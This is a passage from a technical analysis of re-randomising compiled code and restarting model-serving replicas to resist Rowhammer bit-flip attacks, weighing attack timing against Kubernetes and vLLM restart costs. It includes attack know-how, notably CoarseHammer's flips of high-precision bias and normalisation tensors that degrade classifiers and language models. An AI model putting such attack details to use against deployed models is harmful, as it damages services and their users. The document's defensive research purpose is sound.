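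Derya and colleagues measured a recovery rate of 22 bits per hour for a cryptographic key. At a perfectly steady 22 bits per hour, an attacker would need 33 minutes to learn the twelve bits of an offset, so a ten-minute interval would always stop the attack. If the time for each bit instead varied exponentially around the same average, the attacker would have about a 0.04% chance of learning all twelve bits within an interval, or 6% per day, not counting the time for the final flip. The real process is probably closer to the steady case, because each recovered bit combined the results of hundreds of tests, which reduces the variation in time per bit.

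*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight) derives a formula of the same form, but counts attempts instead of time. In its model, an attacker works out a secret key one piece at a time, and the defender replaces the key after a set number of attempts. The example key has four pieces with 256 possible values each, so an attacker needs at most 1,024 attempts if the key never changes. According to the model, replacing the key after every 100 attempts cuts the chance of success within 1,024 attempts to about 0.9%, and replacing it after every four attempts cuts the chance to about 6 in 100 million.

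Evans and colleagues nevertheless call a change every 50 or 100 attempts ineffective, because a persistent attacker will get through. With a change every 100 attempts, their formula gives a 90% chance of success after about 250,000 attempts. An attacker can send that many requests to a network server fairly quickly. At 36 seconds per attempt, the rate of the GPUHammer attack on a graphics card, that many attempts would take more than three months. This kind of defence may therefore work better against memory faults than against the network attacks the chapter discusses, if the attacker has no faster way to learn the layout.

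### Guessing the position

An attacker who learns nothing about the layout can still guess where the target is. Suppose padding moves the target in steps of 16 bytes, the usual alignment of functions, giving it 4,096 / 16 = 256 equally likely offsets within its page. Suppose also that the attacker has a suitable flippable memory cell for each offset and that wrong guesses leave the program running.

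If the layout stays fixed, each failed try rules out one of the 256 offsets. The attacker is equally likely to succeed on any try from the first to the 256th, so the average is (256 + 1)/2 = 128.5 tries. If the operator re-randomises after every try, a failure rules out nothing. Each try then succeeds with probability 1/256, and the average rises to 256 tries. Re-randomising more often than this cannot help, so no schedule can more than double the average number of tries.

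Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, proved this result for any number of positions. With 2^n equally likely positions, re-randomising after every try raises the expected number of tries from (2^n + 1)/2 to 2^n, which is worth at most one extra bit of randomness. They studied PaX address randomisation on 32-bit Linux, which left only 65,536 possible positions for a shared library. Their program found the right position on an Apache web server in an average of 216 seconds over ten trials. They add that frequent re-randomisation can still limit the damage when the layout leaks in some other way, which is the case the interval model describes.

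Adding possible positions for a jump protects against guessing much more than updating more often does. No-ops inside a function can move a jump in steps of one byte instead of 16. If this makes all 4,096 offsets equally likely, the average number of tries an attacker needs against a fixed layout rises from 128.5 to about 2,049.

An attacker may ruin the model sooner by flipping bits at random than by guessing the exact position of a target bit. If a misplaced flip in a compiled model does harm about 1% of the time, as estimated earlier, this takes about 100 flips on average. Updates do not change this figure, because a random flip is about as likely to hit a vulnerable bit in one layout as in another.

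### How long the damage lasts

An update also removes any existing fault, so the damage from one successful flip lasts at most T. Without updates, it can last until the next reboot.

Updates are useful even against an attacker who always succeeds. If an attack takes a fixed time *a* that is shorter than the update interval *T*, the service is damaged for a fraction (*T* − *a*)/*T* of the time. For a 90-second attack, that is 85% with a ten-minute interval, 70% with five minutes and 25% with two minutes.

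The effect is larger when the attack is slow. In the two-stage example with T = 10 minutes, the attacker succeeds about 1.8 times a day, on average only three and a half minutes before the next update, so the service is damaged for about six minutes a day. Updates do not delay the exponential attacker with an average of two hours, and the service is then damaged for about 58 minutes a day. Without updates, either attacker would eventually succeed and leave the service damaged from then on.

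Whether this is good enough depends on what the attacker wants. An attack that lowers accuracy does harm only while the fault lasts, so the operator can choose T to limit how long the model stays damaged. A backdoor may need to work on only one important input, so the chance of any success matters more, and by that measure the results in the table above are much less reassuring.

An operator could remove the fault without changing the layout by regularly restarting the service from a fresh copy of the same library. This would limit the fault's duration just as a new layout would. The copy has to come from a clean source, such as another machine. If the operator copies the library on the affected machine, Linux may read the damaged version from the page cache and write the fault into the new file. A new layout also makes the attacker find the target again.

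Replacing a whole model works better than overwriting parts of it. Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to four bits per training round while a victim continued to train its model, so a flipped value stayed in place until training changed it. On four of the six networks tested this way, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in every run. On the other two, training repaired part of the damage between flips, and accuracy fell to that level in 92% and 44% of runs.

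### When updates give the attacker more chances

So far, a shorter interval has never made things worse, but it can when an update gives the attacker an opportunity they would not otherwise have.

Each new layout is one such opportunity, because it may line up a flippable cell with a target bit. On memory with very few flippable cells, a given layout may be safe simply because it has no such match. In the first section's example of such memory, the chance of a match for a single target bit is 0.26%. An attacker without a match stays without one if the layout never changes, but if the operator draws a new layout every ten minutes, the chance of at least one match in a day's 144 draws is about 31%. The attacker still has to learn the matching layout and use it before the next update. This may be easy for someone who can read every new file, so re-randomising a readable library on such memory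 could make it less safe than leaving it alone.

An operator who has templated the same memory could reduce this risk by rejecting any layout that puts a listed jump at the offset of a known flippable cell. This is practical only where such cells are rare, because on memory that averages more than one per page, almost every offset would match a flippable cell on some page.

The restart may give an attacker another opportunity, because CoarseHammer places its pages while the victim loads its model. In about 16,500 test runs, every prepared page ended up where the researchers intended, and they got it back afterwards for the next load. CoarseHammer attacks weights, so it is only an inference that restarts would also help an attacker place a page of re-randomised code.

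To estimate the possible size of the effect, suppose an attacker can place a page only during loading, does not know the new layout at that moment and has to guess one of 256 offsets. The attack then has a 1/256 chance of succeeding at each restart. The table shows the chance that this attacker succeeds within a day, and the chance that either this attacker or the two-stage attacker does.

| Update interval | Restarts per day | One guess per restart | Either attacker |
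|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 67.6% | 87.4% |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 43.1% | 90.6% |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| 60 minutes | 24 | 9.0% | 99.9% |

The best interval is now neither very short nor very long, because short intervals help an attacker who guesses and long ones help an attacker who learns. If s is the chance of success per restart and T is the interval in hours, the combined chance per hour is approximately T/2 + s/T for short intervals, which is lowest at T = √(2s). The best interval is about 5.3 minutes for s = 1/256 and about 8.5 minutes for s = 1%.

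These figures depend on invented attack times and should not be used as recommendations. They do show that updating as often as possible is not a safe rule when an update involves a restart. An operator could reduce s by adding possible offsets or by starting the new process on a machine where the attacker has no process running.

### Fixed or random intervals?

Random update times are harder for an attacker to predict than regular ones, but in the interval model they usually help the attacker, because the occasional long gap helps more than the many short gaps hurt. Suppose that updates in the two-stage example come at random, with exponentially distributed gaps averaging ten minutes. Updates then come six times an hour on average and a stage finishes at a rate of once an hour, so each stage has a 1/7 chance of finishing before the next update. Both stages finish in time with probability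 1/49, or 2.0%, compared with 1.24% under the regular schedule, and the average time to success falls from 13.4 hours to about 8.2.

The same is true of an attack that always takes 12 minutes. Regular ten-minute updates stop it every time, whereas random updates with the same average let it through in about 30% of intervals. Random gaps reduce the number of successes only when the attack is much shorter than a regular interval. Even then they do not reduce the damage. With a 90-second attack, the service would be damaged 86% of the time under random updates and 85% under regular ones.

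The best-known argument for random timing comes from FlipIt, a game that Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest introduced in 2012. A defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but neither can see who is in control without moving. Each player's score is their time in control minus a penalty for each move. Evenly spaced moves with a random starting point work well against an attacker who gets no information during the game, but badly against one who finds out when the defender last moved, because that attacker can predict the next move and retake control just after it. Exponentially distributed gaps between moves remove this advantage.

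FlipIt only partly models memory faults. In both cases, an attacker can gain control without the defender noticing, and an update restores the defender's control. But a move in FlipIt takes effect immediately, so *a* is zero and the defender can never update quickly enough to prevent an attack. The attacker in FlipIt also cannot see the defender move. On a shared machine, an attacker who can watch the service restart does not have to predict the next update, so random timing gives little protection. It could still help against an attacker who has to prepare for a restart shortly before it happens.

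In Stackelberg models, by contrast, the defender commits to a schedule first, and the attacker sees it and chooses the best response. This matches the adaptive attacker in the threat model. These models also include costs. Suppose *a* is fixed and an attempt costs the attacker the equivalent of c minutes of damage. Attacking is then worthwhile only if T is longer than *a* + c. With a 90-second attack and a cost equivalent to one minute of damage, an interval of two and a half minutes is short enough to deter the attacker. The cost may be close to zero, though, once the attacker has automated everything and rents a place on the machine anyway, so an interval below *a* is safer.

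The defender's costs lead to a less obvious result. Let each update cost the operator as much as k minutes of damage. If T is too long to stop the attack, the operator's loss per minute is

(T − *a*)/T + k/T = 1 + (k − *a*)/T.

If k is smaller than *a*, the loss keeps falling as T gets shorter, so the operator should choose an interval short enough to stop the attack. If k is larger than *a*, every interval causes a greater loss than leaving the service damaged. An intermediate interval is therefore never the best choice in this model. This conclusion depends on *a* being fixed and known. When *a* varies, the losses change gradually and an intermediate interval can be reasonable.

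### Updating in response to events

An operator can also tie updates to events in the service instead of a clock. The clearest example is TASR, which protects C programs against code-reuse attacks (Bigelow, Hobson et al., 2015, *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures*). The attacker has to make the program output the location of its code, then send an input that misuses this code. TASR therefore moves the code whenever the program is about to read an input after writing an output, so that whatever the attacker learned from the output is out of date before it can be used.

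Bigelow and colleagues give two reasons against updating on a timer. Timed updates waste computation when the program is doing nothing an attacker could exploit, and even one second between updates can be long enough for an attacker to leak an address and exploit it over a network. TASR avoids both problems, and it slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 2.1% on average and 10.1% at most.

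TASR's assumptions do not hold for memory faults. A bit-flip attacker can learn a layout by reading a file or timing the cache, and can flip the bit by accessing neighbouring memory. None of this passes through the service's inputs and outputs, so TASR might never move the code at the right moment. Even a well-timed move would probably not help, because TASR changes the virtual addresses of whole blocks of code without copying their contents. The code should therefore stay on the same physical pages at the same offsets, and any bit the attacker had already flipped would stay flipped.

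Tying updates to the attacker's opportunities could still work against trial flips, because the attacker needs the service's answers to judge each flip. An operator could switch to a new layout after a set number of answers, as in the model by Evans and colleagues. But a busy service answers so many requests from ordinary customers that it would reach this number very often, and the attacker would cause only a tiny share of the updates.

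Crashes are a more practical signal, since wrong guesses often cause them. Evans and colleagues suggest re-randomising after a crash, but warn that a sophisticated attacker may find a way to probe the system without causing one. They consider a combination of timed and event-triggered updates most promising. This combination suits model code well because timed updates limit how long silent damage can last, and an extra update after a crash prevents the attacker from building on what the crash revealed.

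Shacham and colleagues point out that a monitor that shuts a server down after a crash makes it easier for an attacker to take the service offline. A monitor that reacts only after ten crashes in a minute still allows nine attempts per minute. Re-randomising after every crash avoids both problems, but it lets an attacker trigger restarts at will. If those restarts help the attacker place memory pages, the operator should start the replacement on another machine after repeated crashes.

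Unlike TASR, Shuffler updates continuously, whatever the program is doing. Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, describe it as a separate thread that keeps rearranging a program's functions while the program runs. They measured an average slowdown across eight applications of 3% with one second between updates, 5% with 100 milliseconds and 12% with 10 milliseconds.

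Shuffler suits memory faults better than TASR because it does not depend on inputs and outputs. Rearranging individual functions should also change their offsets within pages, although Ahmed and colleagues did not test this against bit flips. If Shuffler worked for mathematics libraries, it could change the layout every second without a restart. An attacker who already knew the layout might still have time for a single flip, since CoarseHammer hammers about one page per second. The overhead might also be quite different for a library that spends nearly all its time in a few heavily optimised routines.

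### Setting the interval from measurements

Ahmed and colleagues also used measured attack times to set an upper limit for the update interval. On 17 applications, they timed an attack that reads a running program's code page by page and collects the fragments it needs for code reuse. They took the fastest successful run as the limit. Depending on which set of fragments the attacker needed, the limit was between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, and the average attack took between 3.5 and 5.3 seconds.

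The interval should be based on the fastest attack run, because an attacker who can try again in every interval needs to be fast enough only once. An interval based on the average run would let many attempts succeed. The limit also depends on the attacker's search software. About 85% of the measured time was spent analysing the code and 15% reading it, so better software would lower the limit without any new access to the victim.

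The attacker's progress was also uneven. In the Chromium browser, the attacker found no new kind of fragment between 0.89 and 3.44 seconds because the remaining kinds were rare. An operator should therefore time complete attacks rather than extrapolate from how quickly the attacker gets the first pieces of information.

The limits of a few seconds do not apply to bit flips, since the two attacks have little in common, but the method still applies. An operator could build a library with a known layout, let a test process on the same machine try to find a particular jump and flip it, and record how long this takes. The process should have everything a real attacker might have, including a finished template.

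Such a test can easily show that an interval is too long, but showing that one is short enough is much harder. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 1% per day with ten-minute updates, F(T) has to be below about 0.007%. If none of N independent test attacks succeeds within T, the operator can be 95% confident that F(T) is below roughly 3/N. Establishing the 0.007% bound with that confidence would take about 43,000 failed ten-minute attacks, or almost 300 days of machine time.

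Timing the stages separately needs far fewer runs. A few hundred measurements of how long it takes to learn the layout, and as many of placement and hammering, would be enough to estimate each distribution reasonably well. The operator could then combine the distributions to estimate F(T) for any interval. The estimate would be least reliable for very fast attacks, which are rare in any sample but matter most here, so the operator should choose an interval well below the one the calculation allows.

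## What do rolling updates cost the service?

Rebuilding OpenBLAS takes about a second, but the new build has no effect until the running process restarts. For each update, a replica has to stop taking requests, finish those in progress, restart, load the model's weights and warm up. For a large language model, these steps together can take more than a hundred times as long as the build.

Yan and colleagues write that updates have a negligible effect on performance because the pipeline typically finishes within seconds. That time includes the build but not the restart. They also suggest running several instances and updating them in turn to reduce the effect on availability. This is standard practice and should help, but they report neither the restart time nor the throughput during an update.

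### Capacity lost to updates

A replica that spends d out of every T seconds on updates loses a fraction d/T of its capacity. To keep the throughput of N replicas, the operator needs

M = N / (1 − d/T)

replicas, rounded up. The operator can update N replicas one at a time only if N × d is at most T. Otherwise the first replica is due again before the last has had its turn.

Suppose a service needs 20 working replicas and updates each one every ten minutes (T = 600 seconds). If d is 20 seconds, each replica loses 3.3% of its capacity and the operator needs 21 replicas. Updating them one at a time takes seven minutes, which fits within the ten-minute interval. If d is 180 seconds, each replica loses 30% of its capacity and the operator needs 29. Updating them one at a time would take 87 minutes, so eight or nine replicas have to be updating at any moment.

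One spare replica is enough if (N + 1) × d is at most T, where N is the number of replicas without the spare, d is the time each update takes, and T is the re-randomisation interval. With 20 replicas and a ten-minute interval, each update can take up to about 28.6 seconds.

The average loss understates the effect on small services. With two replicas and a d of 60 seconds, the average loss is 10%, but the service runs at half capacity for two minutes out of every ten. Requests pile up during that time unless one replica can carry the whole load. An edge device with a single copy of the model is unavailable during each update, which adds up to 48 minutes a day at 20 seconds per update.

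### How long a model server takes to start

The most detailed measurements come from Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*. They timed vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, on a server with an Nvidia H100 graphics card. With Llama3.2-3B, a model of about three billion parameters, vLLM took 20.3 seconds from the start of its initialisation until it was ready for requests. They divide this time into six steps:

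1. vLLM loads its software and starts its worker process.
2. It loads the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers.
3. It creates the model's structure and loads the weights.
4. It compiles the model or loads an earlier compilation from a cache.
5. It runs the model once to find out how much memory is free for its cache of intermediate results.
6. It records the sequences of GPU operations that it will replay for each request.

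Loading the weights accounted for only about 7% to 10% of the total. Most steps depended on the CPU, and usually only one or two cores were fully busy. Replacing the H100 with the less powerful L40S made almost no difference, so a faster graphics card would do little to shorten d.

Larger models take longer to start. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports start-up times for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters. vLLM needed 107 seconds: 26 to initialise the process, 58 to initialise the model and 23 for final optimisations. SGLang, another open-source server, needed 141 seconds, mainly because its optimisation stage took 56 seconds.

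The table applies these times to the example with 20 working replicas and a ten-minute interval. The last column adds 30 seconds to finish requests in progress.

| Server and model | Start-up | Capacity lost | Replicas needed | Replicas needed with 30 s of draining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Llama3.2-3B | 20 s | 3.4% | 21 | 22 |
| vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 107 s | 17.8% | 25 | 26 |
| SGLang, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 141 s | 23.5% | 27 | 28 |

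Restarting the larger model every ten minutes takes 25% to 40% more hardware than running it without restarts. This overhead is far larger than the slowdown from the no-ops, which is a few percent.

The figure of 20.3 seconds is favourable because Kabakibo and colleagues left out container start-up and network delays, and because the weights were already in the machine's memory and the compiled model was in vLLM's cache. Handling the compiled model took 11 to 21 seconds without that cache across the models they tested, compared with 3 to 6 seconds with it.

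ObfusBFA may make this cache useless, because the dummy neurons it adds at each load change the sizes of the model's matrices. A compilation made for the old sizes would probably not fit, so vLLM would have to recompile. That would add roughly 8 to 15 seconds, enough to bring Llama3.2-3B close to or beyond the limit of 28.6 seconds for a single spare replica. vLLM would also have to recompile if the operator wanted a new layout for the compiled code itself, since a cached copy keeps the old layout.

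Start-up time also changes with the software version. For the same model, it varied by more than a factor of four across nine major releases of vLLM over a year and a half, so an operator should measure d again after each upgrade. Kabakibo and colleagues offer a simple statistical method for predicting start-up time from properties such as model size. Its predictions were off by at most 2.1 seconds for the five models they used to check it.

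No comparable measurements seem to exist for small image classifiers, the models researchers have used most to test code re-randomisation. They probably start much faster. HammerDodger reloaded the weights of three such models in at most 210 milliseconds, but a restart also has to load the surrounding software, which can take several seconds with a framework such as PyTorch. If d were five seconds, each replica would lose only 0.8% of its capacity.

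### Requests in progress and lost caches

Before a replica restarts, it has to finish its current requests, so the wait depends on the slowest one. An image classifier finishes in about a second or less, but a language model may take a minute or more on a long answer.

Suppose a replica is working on 32 answers at once, and the time each still needs follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds. The slowest answer takes about 41 seconds on average. In that time the replica does only about as much work as it could do in 10 seconds at its full rate, so the operator loses about 31 seconds of the replica's full capacity.

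The operator can set a time limit instead. Kubernetes, an open-source system that many operators use to run replicated services, signals a replica to stop and kills it if it is still running after a grace period. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, this period is 30 seconds by default. In the example, about 80% of updates would then cut off at least one answer. With 20 replicas each updating every ten minutes, the service would lose about 4,600 answers a day. Other replicas could start these again, but the user would wait longer and some work would be repeated.

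A restart also empties the replica's caches. A language model stores intermediate results for the text so far in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new word. vLLM can also reuse these results when a later request begins with the same text, such as an earlier part of the same conversation. After a restart, the replica has to process that text from the beginning. Users with long conversations would notice this most, but nobody appears to have measured how much it slows a service that restarts every ten minutes. Alhozaimy, Menascé and Albanese mention temporarily worse performance as a general drawback of reconfiguring running systems.

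The weights in the vLLM tests loaded quickly because they were in the page cache, but a cache that survives the restart can also pass a flipped bit on to the new process. Reading the weights from disk avoids this risk. Kabakibo and colleagues found that doing so roughly doubled the loading time on a server with four fast solid-state disks, but changed the total start-up time by only about 4%. Slower disks or network storage would take longer.

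Some methods of speeding up restarts do not help with re-randomisation. For example, vLLM has a sleep mode that frees most of the GPU's memory and resumes much faster than a full start. It is faster because it keeps the process alive, but this also keeps the old library loaded.

### Starting the new copy first

An operator can avoid losing capacity by starting the new copy while the old one is still serving requests. Once the new copy is ready, it takes over the traffic, and the old one finishes its remaining requests and stops. The service needs extra memory while both copies are running.

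For small models, starting the new copy before stopping the old one is clearly the better choice. Yan and colleagues count about 818 million bits (102 megabytes) in the weights of ResNet-50, so almost any server has room for a second copy. The two copies still have to share the processor while the new one starts.

A language model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes for its weights at the usual 16 bits per weight. After loading them, vLLM assigns the remaining GPU memory to the KV cache. This normally leaves no room for a second copy of the model on the same card, so the new copy needs an additional card.

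If each copy serves for T seconds and occupies its place for another d seconds while it starts and stops, 20 serving copies need 20 × (1 + d/T) places. For T = 600 and d = 180, that is 26 places instead of 29, because each binary is kept for 780 seconds instead of 600. An operator who wants to limit a layout's whole lifetime to ten minutes has to shorten the serving time to seven minutes, which again requires 29 places.

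Starting the new copy first also lets it start on a machine that the attacker has not templated. Other moving-target defences move a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) while it runs. *Security and Availability Modeling of VM Migration as Moving Target Defense* points out that each move causes some downtime. Such a move would also leave the program's layout unchanged.

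### Rolling updates in Kubernetes

Kubernetes calls a running instance a pod, and a Deployment describes how many identical pods should run and what they should contain. When the operator changes this description, Kubernetes replaces the pods gradually. Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* describes two settings that control the pace. maxUnavailable limits how many pods may be missing during the update, and maxSurge limits how many extra pods may exist. Both default to 25%.

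With 20 replicas, Kubernetes's default settings let the number of available pods fall to 15. A service that needs all 20 should set maxUnavailable to zero, so that Kubernetes removes an old pod only when a new one is ready. The pace then depends on maxSurge, the number of extra pods allowed during the update. If each pod takes 107 seconds to start, replacing all 20 takes about 36 minutes with one extra pod at a time and about seven minutes with five.

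Replacing five pods at a time may still be too slow for SGLang, which takes 141 seconds per group before draining is counted. Kubernetes does not count pods that are shutting down towards these limits, so a rollout can temporarily use more resources than expected. If no graphics cards are spare, each group of new pods has to wait for the old pods to release theirs. With 30 seconds of draining per group, the rollout then takes 684 seconds, longer than the ten-minute interval.

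If the operator changes the description before a rollout has finished, Kubernetes immediately begins removing the pods it has just created and starts on the newest version. If a service's rollouts take longer than T, each would interrupt the one before it. This would waste most of the start-up work, and some pods could keep an old layout for much longer than intended.

Pods last for different lengths of time even when rollouts finish on time. If a rollout takes seven minutes and a new one begins every ten, a pod that Kubernetes creates at the start of one rollout and removes at the end of the next lasts about 17 minutes. If the operator chose T to stay below a particular attack time, this longer lifetime also has to stay below that time.

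Several other default settings assume that updates are rare:

- Kubernetes reports a rollout as stalled after 600 seconds without progress. With a ten-minute interval, the next update is already due by then, so the operator should set a shorter limit.
- It keeps the last ten versions for going back to an earlier one. At one version every ten minutes, the history covers only 100 minutes. An operator who discovers a real software fault after two hours can no longer return to the version before it this way. Returning to an old version would also restore a layout that an attacker may know, so it is better to rebuild the old source code with a new layout.
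- If a container keeps exiting, Kubernetes waits longer before each restart, starting at 10 seconds and doubling up to five minutes. An operator who triggers updates by simply letting the process exit risks adding these delays to d.

A Deployment also gives every pod the same files, although each replica should have its own layout. An init container, which Kubernetes runs before the main container, could compile the library inside each pod as it starts. Kubernetes 1.35 has an experimental option, off by default, that restarts all of a pod's containers in place and runs the init containers again. According to Kubernetes, this is useful when moving a pod is resource-intensive, as with AI training jobs. This restart ignores the grace period, so the operator would first have to take the pod out of service and let it finish its requests.

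### Uncoordinated updates

Researchers on moving-target defences have modelled the conflict between frequent changes and availability. Connell, Menascé and Albanese, in *Performance Modeling of Moving Target Defenses* (2017), consider a group of servers that each reconfigure at random times, independently of one another. If S is the average time a reconfiguration takes and α is the rate at which a working server starts one, the share of servers available is

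A = 1 / (1 + αS).

This is the earlier capacity formula in another form. If S = d and the average time in service between updates is T − d seconds, then α = 1/(T − d) and A = 1 − d/T.

In a test of the model, each of 20 virtual machines was replaced with a fresh copy at every reconfiguration, and the measured availability was within 10% of the prediction. Working backwards from the predicted values suggests that the average reconfiguration time rose from about 87 seconds at the lowest rate to about 164 at the highest, probably because the machines slowed one another down when many restarted at once. Model servers that share a host could also slow one another down, since their start-up depends mainly on the CPU. An operator should therefore measure d with as many replicas restarting together as the schedule requires.

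More importantly, reconfiguration can cause requests to queue even when enough machines are available on average. The test service needed more than five machines to keep up with its requests. When each machine worked for an average of 67 seconds between reconfigurations, about 6.6 were available on average, but for 22.5% of the time there were five or fewer. Requests then piled up, and responses stayed slow for a while even after the machines had returned.

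Similarly, in the example with d = 180 seconds, fewer than 20 of 29 replicas would be available about 36% of the time if they updated at independent random times. The operator would need 38 replicas to bring this below 1%. With evenly spaced updates, 29 are always enough, so coordination saves nine replicas. Regular intervals are usually also safer against an attacker, as the previous section showed.

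Connell and colleagues suggest limiting how many servers may reconfigure at once. *Performance Modeling of Moving Target Defenses with Reconfiguration Limits* (Connell, Menasce and Albanese, 2021) later took up this idea. A limit also protects a service that re-randomises after every crash. If an update takes 107 seconds, an attacker who can cause a crash every 107 seconds keeps one replica permanently out of service, and one who can do it more often takes out several. Once the limit is reached, further updates have to wait or lapse.

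Their model can also find the fastest schedule that a service can sustain. In one example with 20 machines and a reconfiguration time of 60 seconds, each machine had to work for at least 43.5 seconds between reconfigurations to keep queues from becoming too frequent. They then consider an attacker whose chance of success rises steadily to 100% after 100 seconds. That chance is 43.5% after 43.5 seconds, so even the fastest sustainable schedule gives poor protection.

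For evenly spaced updates, the shortest affordable interval is

T = d × M / (M − N).

An operator who needs 20 replicas and owns 25 can update each one every 5d seconds, where d is the start-up time. With the 30-billion-parameter model, that is 535 seconds for vLLM and 705 seconds for SGLang, so SGLang cannot meet a ten-minute interval. More hardware shortens the interval, but a binary's lifetime cannot fall below d, because the new process already occupies memory while it starts. Even at vLLM's start-up time of 107 seconds, each layout exists for longer than the 66 to 96 seconds that DeepHammer needed to flip its bits. Restarts alone therefore cannot stop an attacker who works at that speed and learns each new layout at once.

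### Earlier systems that rebuild their own replicas

Restarting servers with freshly randomised programs predates ObfusBFA. In *Proactive obfuscation*, Roeder and Schneider (2010) generated different executables with the same behaviour and periodically restarted servers with them, to limit how many replicas an attacker could control at once. They built a distributed firewall and a distributed storage service this way, and found that the restarts added little to the overhead of managing the replicas.

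This result is encouraging but does not transfer directly to model servers. Roeder and Schneider measured the overhead relative to protocols that already keep several servers in agreement and can tolerate the loss of some, so their baseline already included spare replicas. A model service normally sends each request to just one replica, so every restart removes useful capacity.

*Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, by Platania, Obenshain and colleagues, describes a system for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The system needs four replicas to tolerate one that an attacker controls, and two more to also keep working normally while another restarts. At each restart, a replica recompiles its program with a new random seed. The researchers also prepared the new copy in a spare virtual machine and switched over only when it was ready, which reduced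 the interruption to about eight seconds, most of it spent shutting down the old machine.

They consider the intervals of 5 to 15 minutes proposed in some earlier papers too aggressive, because these leave little time to restore a replica's data and add overhead they regard as unnecessary. In their model, one restart a day across the whole system can be enough for a 95% chance of surviving 30 years. But the model assumes that an attacker compromises each replica independently and, in one example, has a 46% chance of doing so within a year. A memory fault that takes minutes to produce requires a very different schedule. The objection about restoring data matters less for a model server, whose weights never change, but it still applies to the KV cache.

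### A binary that keeps changing

Giving each of twenty replicas its own new layout every ten minutes requires 2,880 builds a day. Compiling them all takes only about 48 minutes of computing time. Release procedures are harder to scale, because most are designed for programs that stay the same for days or weeks.

Each build needs a test. At ResNet-50's 1.08 seconds per image, running 100 images through every build would take 86 hours of computing time a day, enough to keep three or four machines busy. A shorter test can be stricter, because no-ops do not change the arithmetic and a new build should therefore produce exactly the same numbers as a reference build. A few inputs that exercise all the important routines may be enough to reveal a mistake. The test should also measure speed, since one padded library was 5% slower than the original. The operator can do all this before the replica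 stops, so testing adds nothing to d. But the operator has to keep finished builds secret, because anyone who can read them learns the future layouts.

Many organisations sign their software with a cryptographic key to prove where it came from. A person may have to approve the signature for an important release, but nobody can do that 2,880 times a day. An automatic system therefore needs access to the key, and whoever takes control of that system can sign anything.

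The alternative is to sign only the compiler and the program's intermediate form, which stay the same. Platania and colleagues use a similar approach. Each of their servers builds its own version of the program from a read-only disc that holds a clean operating system, the compiler and the intermediate form. The random seed comes from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that also holds the server's permanent key.

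Attestation, which lets one machine prove to another what software it is running, raises the same problem. Typically, a TPM signs hashes of the software, and the other machine compares them with a list of approved values. Any change to a file changes its hash, so if the library changes every ten minutes, someone has to add each new hash to the list before the replica starts, or the check has to cover the compiler and its inputs instead of the library it produces.

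Hashes can also reveal the layout if the random seed is easy to guess. An attacker who knows the build process can try possible seeds and compare the resulting hashes. If each build takes one second, a random 64-bit seed, as Platania and colleagues use, is safe against this. But if the builder took its seed from the clock, in whole seconds, an attacker who could place the build within a ten-minute window would have only 600 seeds to try.

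Crash reports list the addresses at which a program failed. When every replica has a different layout, the same fault appears at a different address in each one, and the operator needs the matching build to find the line of source code. The operator can recreate a build from its seed and the exact versions of its compiler and source, so storing these is enough. This record must stay secret while the build is in use. It also helps detect attacks, because comparing the code in a crash dump with the original file can reveal a flipped bit.

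The build system becomes an attractive target. It can put new code on every replica every ten minutes without human review, so an attacker who controls it no longer needs to flip bits. If a memory fault damages one of the intermediate files that ObfusBFA reuses, every later build can also contain the error until the system reads a clean copy. The build system should therefore run on a machine without other customers' programs and check its input files before each build.

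The component that triggers the restarts also needs protection, because an attacker who can stop it keeps the current layout in place. Platania and colleagues run it on a separate computer and restart the servers through remotely controlled power switches on an isolated network. In their virtualised version, the trigger depends on the software that manages the virtual machines, and they recommend that version only to operators who trust this software.

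## Which attacks does re-randomisation not stop?

Re-randomisation stops attackers who must hit a particular bit and do not know where it is. CoarseHammer, the attack on weights by Abumandour and colleagues, does not need an exact position because it can use a flip of any bit in certain small parts of a model. Re-randomisation also fails against attackers who only want to cause a crash, who can read each new build, who can finish before the next build arrives, or who attack memory that the operator never rebuilds.

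### An attack without exact targets

Quantised models store most of their parameters as 8-bit numbers. Flipping one bit can change such a parameter only by a limited amount, so it usually does little harm. But the software that runs these models keeps a few tensors (arrays of parameters) at higher precision. In image classifiers these are the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. In language models they are mainly the normalisation weights, which rescale values as they pass between layers. Biases are kept at higher precision because a rounding error in one would shift every output the layer adds it to, and because a model has so few of them that the added precision takes little extra space.

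Abumandour and colleagues compared random flips in the two kinds of tensor. In the image classifier ResNet18, the median flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in an 8-bit tensor did not change accuracy. The median high-precision flip also changed 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for the 8-bit tensors.

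They then simulated the attack 1,000 times on each of ten models, flipping randomly chosen bits of the high-precision tensors and assuming that every flip would succeed. Six of the models were small networks that classify images or spoken words. On each of these, at least 89.8% of runs reduced accuracy to random guessing within 32 flips. The other four were language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, where at least 81.5% of runs had the same effect within 64 flips. Storing the ordinary weights at 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 made little difference.

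These results are consistent with the earlier finding that random flips in weights are mostly harmless. Spreading 64 flips over all the parameters hardly changed the median accuracy of most models. The 8-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in the six small networks and more than 99.96% in the language models, so a random flip almost always lands in them. CoarseHammer's flips, by contrast, are random only within a region the attacker chooses.

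### The odds of finding a usable memory cell

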